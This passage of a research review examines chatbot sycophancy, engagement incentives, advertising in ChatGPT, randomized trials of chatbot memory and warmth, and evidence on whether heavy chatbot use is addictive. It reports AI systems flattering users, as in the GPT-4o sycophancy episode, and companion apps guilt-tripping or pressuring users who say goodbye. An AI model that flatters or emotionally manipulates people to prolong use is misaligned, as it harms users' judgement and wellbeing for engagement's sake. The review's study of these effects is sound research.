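Some of OpenAI's testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI had tried several candidates on users. Four employees said that people preferred this one's answers and were more likely to come back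 to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that it was too eager to keep the conversation going.

Even if OpenAI scored each reply separately in training, choosing which version to release by how many users return makes the replies' later effects count, because whether someone returns tomorrow depends partly on how today's replies affected them. A company that keeps releasing the version with the best return rate will tend to favour any model habit that brings people back, good or bad, even if nobody trained the model to have it.

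According to OpenAI, the sycophancy came mainly from a change in what training rewarded for all users, and the profile played a smaller part. The update included improvements to memory, which OpenAI had seen make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that pleases people on the day but that they regret a month later. It would not help the writer in the example, who is more satisfied after ten weeks of praise than after ten weeks of criticism.

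Restoring the earlier version did not fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the last couple of updates too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

A more direct way to prolong a conversation is to object when someone tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether each final response put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

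An average of 37.4% of the responses in five of the apps did so. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, never did so.

These tactics did not rely on a stored profile. The researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations, so each companion could draw on only a few messages. Flourish's result suggests that a company's aims matter, though one app is weak evidence. The audit cannot show that any of the companies wanted this behaviour. Users create many of Character.ai's characters and may have written some to be clingy, and a language model could have learned guilt trips from human conversations in its training data.

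Three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults then tested the effect of these tactics. In one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, said goodbye and received one of six replies, five based on tactics from the apps. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these tactics or a neutral reply, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

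| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

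Every tactic increased activity. The most effective one raised the number of messages by more than 14 times the neutral group's average, consistent with the paper's headline figure of an up to 14-fold increase. The multiple is large because people who got a neutral reply wrote almost nothing more. The gain in time spent was about 80 seconds.

Curiosity explained much of the extra activity after the promise of one more thing, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five tactics. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely. These people used the chatbot for longer than they chose to, which critics of profiling need to show, but the extra use lasted a minute or two and the study did not follow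 anyone afterwards.

A third experiment tested whether the promise of one more thing worked better on people who had chatted longer, and found that it worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes. The effect could still be larger after months, and De Freitas and colleagues think guilt in particular might work better on people who feel close to a companion chatbot.

The last column of the table shows that the neediest and most forceful replies made people much more inclined to abandon the app, but the promise of one more thing did not. Companies that want to avoid losing customers might therefore stop using the crude tactics but keep promising one more thing, which is the most effective tactic.

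ChatGPT often ends an answer by offering to do something else. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed discussions of sycophancy on Reddit's ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025. Some users thought these offers were there to maximise engagement. Their suspicion does not establish the motive, since an offer to take the next step can also save people effort. By a rough keyword count, about 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction.

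### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI has shown advertisements in ChatGPT's free plan and its cheap Go subscription since February 2026, starting in the United States. Cox (2026) reports in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* that an advertisement related to the user's prompt often appears below the answer. According to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

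*Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the advertisements depend on the topic of the current conversation, not on past chats or memories. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a specialised language model that interprets what the user wants over several messages, and an auction that helps decide which advertisement appears. This is close to the market in intentions that Chaudhary and Penn predicted, but the winning bidder gets a labelled space below the answer rather than influence over its content.

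OpenAI also uses information from outside the chat. Advertisers can upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. Cox found that advertisers can target the people on a list only if it has more than 25,000 entries, but they can use shorter lists to exclude people. *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (Buchodi, 2026) describes a security researcher's test, which showed that OpenAI's code on advertisers' websites can link a visit to the visitor's ChatGPT account. The code can report what the person searches for, reads and buys.

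Advertising makes additional prompts more valuable to OpenAI because each one gives the company another chance to show an advertisement and more information about which one to show. However, none of these reports describes ChatGPT wording an answer to suit an advertiser or to prolong a chat.

### When longer conversations cost money

The company pays for the computing behind every reply. Suppose a reply costs one cent and the advertisement below it earns two. A hundred extra messages from a free user would then bring the company a dollar in profit, but the same hundred from a subscriber who sees no advertisements would cost it a dollar. A flat fee therefore rewards the company for making subscribers want to renew, but not for prolonging their conversations.

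People who pay for finished work also give companies a reason to keep conversations short. Someone who wants a program fixed or a contract drafted can try a competitor if a chatbot drags out the job. Customers of companion chatbots, however, pay for the conversation itself, and the makers can also charge for attachment directly. A former OpenAI researcher told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety.

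Even for companion apps, holding people's attention doesn't guarantee a profit. De Freitas and colleagues note that the makers of many such apps boast of sessions as long as those on gaming platforms, but the apps lose many of their users over time. Character.ai, one of the best known, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In its statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames legal, regulatory and operational difficulties and says the service will close if no suitable buyer comes forward. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, according to the court papers, the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs.

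Those costs are themselves a deterrent. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that several families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots. But a company short of money also has more reason to try to get more revenue from its remaining users.

### What OpenAI measured and what it gave up

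The best public evidence that a chatbot company set a target for usage concerns OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company. That August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 as the default, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

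The 5% goal is compatible with OpenAI's stated aim of "healthy engagement", since it measures the number of users rather than the hours they spend, and new users count towards it as much as existing users who return more often. But it gave staff an incentive to bring people back without encouraging them to ask why those people had come.

OpenAI has also acted against this incentive. It announced that it would retire GPT-4o altogether on 13 February 2026, although some users who were strongly attached to the model protested, partly because they found its successor cold. The company said 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. The decision therefore risked losing only a tiny part of ChatGPT's audience.

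## Trials that compared chatbots with and without memory of the user

Two large trials have tested the effect of memory by randomly giving some people chatbots with a stored profile of them and others chatbots without one. Kirk and colleagues, who found that early ratings overstated the lasting appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots, ran the longer trial. Akbulut and colleagues ran the other, which lasted five days.

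The chatbots without a profile could still infer things about their users during a conversation, so these trials measure only the added effect of information from earlier days or from a questionnaire.

### Five versions of one chatbot

In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, just over 2,000 British adults chatted with an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The participants were chosen to resemble the census population. The researchers randomly varied how strongly the chatbot encouraged a relationship with the user, whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot could use their earlier chats.

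To vary relationship-seeking, the researchers shifted the internal state of Llama-3.1-70B along a chosen direction, much as Chen and colleagues did with users' attributes. They found the direction by training on thousands of pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. The trial set the size of the shift, λ, to −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. At +1 the chatbot jokes, claims feelings and experiences of its own, and shows a personal interest in the user. At −1 it is cold and formal, and at 0 it behaves as Meta released it.

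Written instructions could also make a chatbot friendlier, but users can override them. In simulated chats where the user asked the chatbot to be less friendly, the scores of models given such instructions dropped by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking. The scores of strongly steered versions changed by less than a quarter of a point.

However, steering also affected sycophancy, with test scores rising from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. The trial used a somewhat narrower range of λ, but its warmer versions probably still flattered people more, so it cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement.

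### Liking the chatbot less and missing it more

People rated the chatbot after every conversation, on scales from 0 to 100. After the first, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grown to like the others. They never rated the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful.

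Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended, which the researchers call separation distress. It rose over the month with every version, but faster with the warmer, relationship-seeking ones, and averaged 6.04 points higher with them. People who used the warmer versions also felt better understood (by 10.3 points), relied on the chatbot slightly more and were slightly more comfortable confiding in it. At the end of the month, their wish for future AI companionship was 5.83 points higher. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and the chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to that wish a month later.

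Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an activity gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in individuals by fitting one trend line to each person's ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and another to their separation distress, which was used as a measure of wanting.

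| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45% | 13% |
| Liking fell | 23% | 19% |

The 23% whose liking fell while their wanting rose showed what the researchers call signals of dependency formation. Relationship-seeking made this pattern more common. For about every 20 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern (a "number needed to harm" of about 20), a difference of about 5 percentage points. The number was 12 when the researchers compared warm chatbots discussing personal matters with cold ones discussing policy.

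"Harm" is a strong word for this outcome. The classification depends only on whether each line slopes up or down, so very small changes could produce the pattern. Separation distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Sadness at an ending is also a loose measure of wanting, since people can be sad when a film finishes without wanting to watch it again.

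The researchers therefore also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could leave at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% in the trial where people chatted only once. This is consistent with growing attachment, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. People were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm versions than to cold ones, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest version, perhaps to see how it would respond.

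A month with a warm chatbot made no detectable difference to people's emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and connection to others). For emotional health, the 95% range ran from 0.10 standard deviations worse to 0.06 better, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.09 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. Comparison with the single-conversation trial suggests that discussing policy had improved emotional health and that discussing personal matters had not affected it.

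The effects were strongest at a moderate dose (λ = 0.5). At λ = 1, people found the chatbot less appealing and became less attached to it. To see where commercial chatbots fall on the λ scale, the team gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model matched a λ of 0.27. Developers were therefore moving towards the dose that had the most effect in the trial. The survey includes no models released in 2026, so it cannot show whether the trend has continued.

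### What memory added

Memory did much less than warmth. In the table, "none" means no statistically significant effect.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking (compared with avoiding) | Personal topics (compared with policy) | Memory (compared with none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +5.4 | None | None |
| How likeable it was | +7.4 | +2.1 | None |
| How helpful it was | None | −4.3 | None |
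| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 | +3.0 |
| Feeling that AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 | +4.5 |
| Emotional health, in standard deviations | None | −0.09 | None |

The shift towards seeing the chatbot as a friend is consistent with the argument for socioaffective alignment, and critics of profiling could call it an early step towards dependence. But it was about a fifth as large as the shift that warmth produced, and most people still thought of the chatbot as a tool.

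On attachment, Kirk and colleagues report that memory improved some markers of relational health over time but had no effect on most measures. They tested whether warmth, topic and the two combined produced a dependency pattern, in which people's wanting rises while their liking falls, but did not test whether memory did.

The average may also understate the effect of memory in intimate conversations. Half the participants spent the month discussing policy, so their chatbots had more opinions than personal details to remember. The main statistical model did not test whether memory had a larger effect on people who talked about their own lives.

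Of the people whose chatbot had memory of them, 84% thought it was personalised, compared with 33% of the others. But people also rated warm chatbots 8.9 points more personalised than cold ones, even when the chatbots had no memory. A friendly manner can apparently make people feel known by a chatbot that has no record of them. The researchers think this illusion may partly explain why real memory added so little.

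This trial resembles the one that would best test the third position, except that it varied the chatbot's warmth instead of its training goal. Warmth had a much larger effect than the profile. But nobody had trained this chatbot to use its memories to bring people back. A commercial chatbot trained on return visits might learn to mention last night's argument when someone would otherwise leave, and the trial cannot show how well that would work.

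### Two kinds of profile over five days

Akbulut and colleagues made the profile their main subject, comparing session summaries and a questionnaire portrait with no profile at all. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and found it more competent and useful. Neither profile changed how close they felt or how quickly closeness grew. Nor did it affect how much they regretted sharing or how creepy they found the chatbot. (The caption to one of the paper's charts suggests effects on regret and creepiness, but the reported tests found none.)

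After the last session, the researchers measured over-reliance by asking participants to find alternative uses for a household item. Some of the uses the chatbot suggested were impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers, though everyone received the full amount. Those whose chatbots had a profile of them accepted no more impossible suggestions than the control group did.

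The memory group accepted more of the *plausible* suggestions, by about half a suggestion on average. Memory might have made people more receptive to the chatbot in general without impairing their judgement. Accepting a good suggestion is not over-reliance, but the same receptiveness might be a problem if the suggestions came from an advertiser.

There were also signs that memory led people to reveal more about themselves. The number of personal details people disclosed in their messages rose in every group, but it rose faster with memory, adding about 0.4 disclosures per conversation by the fifth day. Participants with memory-enabled chatbots did not report deeper or more intimate conversations than the control group, so they may not have noticed that they were revealing more. If the effect is real, having a profile of a user helps a chatbot collect more information for it, which is part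 of what critics fear. An ordinary explanation is that a chatbot with memory can ask follow-up questions, such as how yesterday's quarrel ended.

These two findings are exploratory. The researchers did not name them in advance as tests of their main questions or correct them for the number of comparisons. At the usual significance threshold, about one test in twenty gives a false positive when there is no effect, and the paper reports more than twenty exploratory comparisons. The disclosure finding has some support from an earlier study, cited in *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), in which a public health chatbot's long-term memory led people to disclose more about their health.

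Other exploratory results went against the critics' fears. After the first session, people in both profile groups said they were less likely than the control group to take the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them too soon, but that cannot explain the memory group's reaction, because its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Unlike the control chatbot, it had instructions to personalise its answers, and the researchers think these may account for the difference. If so, some apparent effects of a profile may come from telling a model to personalise, as Jain and colleagues suspected in their work on sycophancy.

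By the end of the study, all groups had become more accepting of people who seek advice, care or friendship from chatbots. Acceptance of seeking advice increased less in the two profile groups than in the control group.

The questionnaire portrait had one effect that remained significant after correction. After five days of taking advice from a chatbot, people in the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those in the questionnaire group did not, and they ended the study more comfortable asking experts than the control group was. The researchers speculate that a chatbot that continues yesterday's conversation seems more human, while one that uses a large bank of data seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to use it in place of a person. The trial did not test this explanation, but the result suggests that a larger profile does not always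 bring people closer to a chatbot.

### How much the null results rule out

The five-day trial did not detect an effect of memory on closeness. Average closeness was 0.025 points higher with memory than without, on a scale where the average was about 4.2, and the published figures imply a 95% range from about 0.23 points lower to 0.28 points higher. In the control group, closeness rose by about 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. Memory could therefore have raised closeness by almost half that amount without the trial detecting it, but it is unlikely to have mattered as much as repeated use.

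A slow effect is harder to rule out. Closeness grew by 0.03 points more per session with memory, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it were real and continued for 20 sessions, it would add up to 0.6 points, as much as the whole rise in the control group. The month-long trial offers some reassurance, since memory still had no effect on appeal or wellbeing after 20 sessions. Neither trial shows how memory affects someone who has confided in the same chatbot for two years.

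Participants in both trials noticed the memory, so a failure to notice it cannot explain the null results. *M2HRI* (2026), a very small study of robots that converse, found a similar contrast between noticing memory and being affected by it. Robots with memory scored far higher for awareness of people's preferences, but the improvement in how natural the conversation felt was much smaller.

Akbulut and colleagues used limited profiles, made up of summaries and questionnaire answers, and told the model not to speculate further about the person. Their chatbot had no access to email, browsing history or calendars, and they say such access might produce different effects. Commercial products can already use some of these sources.

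An average can also hide a few people who react strongly. Kirk and colleagues found that people who already used AI heavily reported 11 points more separation distress than those who rarely or never did. People with poorer social health found the chatbot less engaging but wanted more AI companionship afterwards. However, none of the groups they examined was especially sensitive to the combination of a warm chatbot and personal topics. Kirk and colleagues did not report whether any group was especially sensitive to memory.

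### Why a fixed schedule cannot test return visits

A trial that pays participants to use a chatbot every weekday cannot measure whether memory would make them return more or less often. If a woman would open a chatbot six evenings a week with memory and three without it, the trial would record five sessions a week in either case. Both large trials also set the approximate length of each conversation.

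A fixed schedule gives users of chatbots with and without memory the same amount of contact, so any difference between them comes from the memory itself and not from extra use. But it also prevents a trial from measuring what may be the most important route to dependence. If memory brings people back more often, and more contact makes them more attached, then memory could cause attachment even though it has no effect at equal use. In both trials, some forms of attachment grew with repeated use, so it is plausible that more contact increases attachment. Neither trial could test whether memory brings people back more often.

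Drop-out rates are a poor substitute for measuring return visits. In the five-day trial, about 10% of those who started did not finish, with no significant difference between groups. But participants earned 20 dollars an hour plus a bonus for completing the study, and the researchers excluded anyone who missed a day, so participants may have come back for the money.

Kirk and colleagues also had participants discuss with the chatbot each week whether they were willing to continue with the study. They have reserved the results for a separate paper, which may show whether memory affects a stated wish to return, though participants were paid.

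### Longer studies of memory

*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) describes a four-month trial in which 40 people kept a diary with "Luke", a chatbot companion built on GPT-4.1-mini, writing about whatever they liked. In each of 1,872 sessions, the software randomly gave Luke one of seven memory set-ups, ranging from a bare summary of past chats to all the earlier conversations. Luke answered 70% of factual questions about earlier conversations correctly with the fullest memory, compared with 20% with the summary alone. Users' satisfaction differed little between set-ups. After the researchers removed unusable ratings, the average for every set-up was within 0.06 standard deviations of the average for the summary alone.

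Part of the explanation is that Luke seldom used what it could recall. When one user said she would relax with the music Luke had recommended, Luke wished her a peaceful moment and named none of the music, though the same model could list the artists when asked directly. When users referred to the past, the model's replies showed memory of the topic only 22% of the time, even with every past conversation in its context. Users also rarely referred to the past. Satisfaction was about half a standard deviation higher in sessions where a reply did show this memory, but this is a correlation from 48 sessions.

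These results suggest that storing more adds little unless the chatbot uses it well. A future model that brought up the right memory at the right time could have effects not seen in the existing trials. However, every set-up in *MemUse* included at least a summary, so the study did not test a chatbot without memory. Users also had to spend at least an hour a month with Luke and write about 2,000 words. The set-up changed from session to session, so the study could not compare people who used a version with less memory for months with people who used one with more.

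In *MEM-STRESS*, 60 adults had a session every two days for four weeks with a stress-support chatbot that remembered past conversations. For half of them, the chatbot also received data on sleep, heart rate and activity from a smart ring. Participants with the ring praised the personalisation three times as often (44% against 14%). Their stress scores fell by 14% from their starting level, compared with 4% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shimgekar and colleagues did not assign people at random. They recruited them with different flyers, one of which offered the chance to try a smart ring, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Because the sessions were on fixed days, this study also could not measure whether people would choose to return.

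The companies have much better data on return visits, since they know who opens a chatbot, when, and whether memory was on. Comparing users who keep memory on with those who switch it off would mislead, because people choose the setting themselves. A staged launch allows a fairer comparison if the company chooses at random who gets the feature first. OpenAI instead staged the launch of its new memory system by subscription, and paying subscribers differ from free users in many other ways.

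## Whether heavy chatbot use amounts to addiction

The trials of chatbot memory could not show whether people find a chatbot hard to leave, because the researchers decided how often participants used it. In other studies, researchers have let people chat for longer than required, checked whether they carried on afterwards, or paid them to stop. None of these studies randomly varied the information the chatbot had about its users, so they can show whether chatbot use in general is addictive, but not whether profiles make it more so.

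### What a diagnosis requires

ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current manual of diseases, recognises gambling disorder and gaming disorder as the two disorders due to addictive behaviours. It has no entry for chatbots, though a doctor could use its residual category for other addictive behaviours. A diagnosis of gaming disorder requires the three core features described earlier, plus either marked distress or significant impairment in an important part of life, such as family, education or work. The symptoms must usually last 12 months, but a doctor can diagnose a severe case sooner.

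| Requirement | What it might look like with a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Impaired control | Someone means to stop at eleven and is still chatting at three, night after night |
| Rising priority | They give up football and ignore friends' messages in order to chat |
| Continuation despite harm | They carry on after a warning at work for lateness |
| Distress or impairment | They lose the job |

Most researchers have relied on the kind of questionnaire that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues criticise, rather than testing for these requirements directly. They could often get better evidence by observing what people do when they are free to stop, or when someone asks them to.

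### Impaired control

In one study, few participants kept using a companion chatbot afterwards, which is some evidence that these chatbots don't quickly become hard to give up. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Four weeks later, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. In the Replika group, 14 people (22%) had continued after the study ended, compared with 40 (62%) in the word-game group. By then, only six people were still using Replika, while 26 were still playing the games.

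Replika was therefore less habit-forming than a daily puzzle, at least for people who had not sought it out. People who download a companion chatbot because they are lonely may respond differently from people paid to try one. Only 78 people completed the three weeks with Replika, so the trial could also have missed a severe reaction that affects one user in several hundred.

Researchers have also asked existing users to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty assistants and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages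 sent from any device. People who kept to the ban earned $80 for 14 days or $5.71 for one day.

In the 14-day group, 49 of the 263 people who finished the study (19%) broke the ban, compared with 20 of 237 (8%) in the one-day group. If each day of the longer ban had carried the same independent risk as the single day, about 70% would have broken it. Most people evidently did not find the ban harder to keep as it went on, though the larger payment probably helped. Some of those who broke it may have needed AI for work. The count could also be too low, because the researchers relied on self-reports to detect the use of other assistants on phones.

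People in the trial showed little sign of withdrawal. Going without AI had no significant effect on their emotional state. However, Zhao and colleagues report no direct measure of craving, and an average over two weeks could hide a miserable first day or two. People also did not binge when the ban ended. Two weeks later, the 14-day group reported using AI less than the one-day group did, by 0.43 standard deviations, though ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference between the groups.

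Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and those who would have found it hardest may have refused. The results suggest that most people who use ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks can stop for two weeks if paid, but they provide little evidence about people who spend every evening with a companion chatbot.

### Rising priority

If people were becoming addicted to a chatbot, they should spend more time on it as the weeks pass. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They averaged 5.3 minutes, and this changed little over the four weeks. Most people apparently did little more than the study required, although the heaviest user averaged almost 28 minutes a day.

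The chatbot's design affected how long people used it. Those who typed spent 4.4 minutes a day, those who had a professional-sounding voice version spent 5.6, and those who had a more expressive and emotionally responsive voice spent 6.2. Speech is slower than reading, which may explain some of the gap between typing and talking.

A chatbot can also take priority because the alternatives become less appealing. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 people, including a group without a chatbot. The others discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot in 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one or one that challenged the user's views.

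By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than that of people who used the neutral chatbot. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. But they still spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

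These chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so the effects did not depend on a stored profile. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was considering or had done something questionable, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the difference between a flattering chatbot and a neutral one may be smaller in everyday use.

In the trial that banned AI, the 14-day group reported more frequent in-person contact than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations, and its advantage in daily social contact grew as the ban went on. When the researchers asked participants how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the answers described turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues.

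Ordinary use of an assistant can therefore crowd out human contact. This falls short of the clinical criterion, because someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of phoning their mother has not decided that the chatbot matters more than she does, and may not notice that they have stopped phoning her.

### Loneliness and other harm

A diagnosis also requires harm, and the harm researchers have studied most is loneliness. In a month-long study, Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end, reported more problematic use and socialised less.

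The assigned conditions made only small differences. Each person either typed or used one of the two voices, and had personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. For the same amount of daily use, people who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. Among the heaviest users, the advantages of voice faded, and those with the professional-sounding voice socialised less than those who typed.

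Participants chose how long to chat, so the link between heavy use and the problems does not show that heavy use caused them. For example, two women could begin the month equally lonely, but one separates from her husband in the second week and starts talking to ChatGPT for twenty minutes a night. By the end of the month, the separation has made her lonelier than the other woman, more attached to the chatbot and a heavier user.

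Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' initial loneliness, which cannot remove the effect of later events. They also first measured dependence after a week of use, when the chatbot might already have affected it. Across all participants, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly during the month. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain either change.

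Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in OpenAI's data from ordinary users. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, they ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. Very heavy use was again associated with signs of dependence, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode were slightly more likely than others to call it a friend, though only a minority of either group did, and to feel distressed when its voice or personality changed. These comparisons have the same weakness as the trial's, because the researchers did not assign people to heavy use.

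The ban on AI is better evidence of cause, because the participants who stopped for two weeks were chosen at random. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, which would move a typical participant from the 50th to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. Two weeks after the ban, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations. Using an AI assistant for practical tasks therefore seems to make people slightly lonelier.

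But loneliness may not depend on how long people chat. The heaviest users benefited no more from stopping than lighter users did, although they should have benefited most if each extra minute made people lonelier. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more of their day. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those paid to give up AI for two weeks may have made a point of seeing friends.

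Companion chatbots might instead reduce loneliness, because many people use them to feel less alone. The best evidence comes from experiments by Julian De Freitas and others, published in 2026 as *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) summarise the work in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* as showing that talking to an AI companion can temporarily reduce loneliness, particularly when people feel heard. However, Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference in loneliness or social health between people who used Replika for three weeks and the word-game players. Both results could hold if chatting relieves loneliness for a short time but doesn't lead to more friendships.

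Slight loneliness is also much less serious than significant impairment. The two-week ban had no significant effect on general wellbeing or time spent working. At the follow-up, the 14-day group felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. These effects are much smaller than losing a job or failing a year at university, though an average across ordinary users could easily hide a few people who had done either.

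### Two studies that lasted a year

ICD-11's 12-month guideline makes longer studies particularly useful. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 (25%) had stopped. Those who had made chatbots a bigger part of their daily lives at the start were more likely to have continued (odds ratio 1.95). Using them mainly for companionship did not predict continued use.

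People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey had lower wellbeing and spent less time with others in person. Heavy use at the start predicted lower wellbeing a year later only indirectly, through continued use, and this link was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

Zhang and colleagues think chatbots may lower wellbeing by displacing human contact. But they measured chatbot use, human contact and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so less contact and lower wellbeing could instead have led to more chatbot use. For example, a man whose friends have moved away may see fewer people, be unhappy and open Character.AI more often as a result. The study also lost 63% of its original participants, largely because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them.

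Suh and colleagues looked for early warning signs of problematic use in 114 adults who had taken part in a five-week experiment on social and emotional uses of AI in 2024. In that experiment, participants asked to use a chatbot daily became more attached to it but not measurably more dependent on it. A year later, those who had said in 2024 that they used AI for company or to escape their problems scored about half a point higher than the others on a five-point scale of problematic use.

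Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, while frequency of use accounted for 22%. People who originally wanted practical help were also more likely to report problems if they now used AI for emotional purposes. Screening people only by hours of use could therefore miss those at risk.

Part of this result may be circular, because the scale for problematic use includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. The researchers also dropped the scale's questions about failed attempts to cut down and about feeling anxious or irritable without access, because these overlapped with another questionnaire in the survey. The question about cutting down came closest to measuring impaired control. The researchers measured problematic use only once, so they could not tell whether it had worsened for anyone over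 the year.

### Three kinds of self-described addiction

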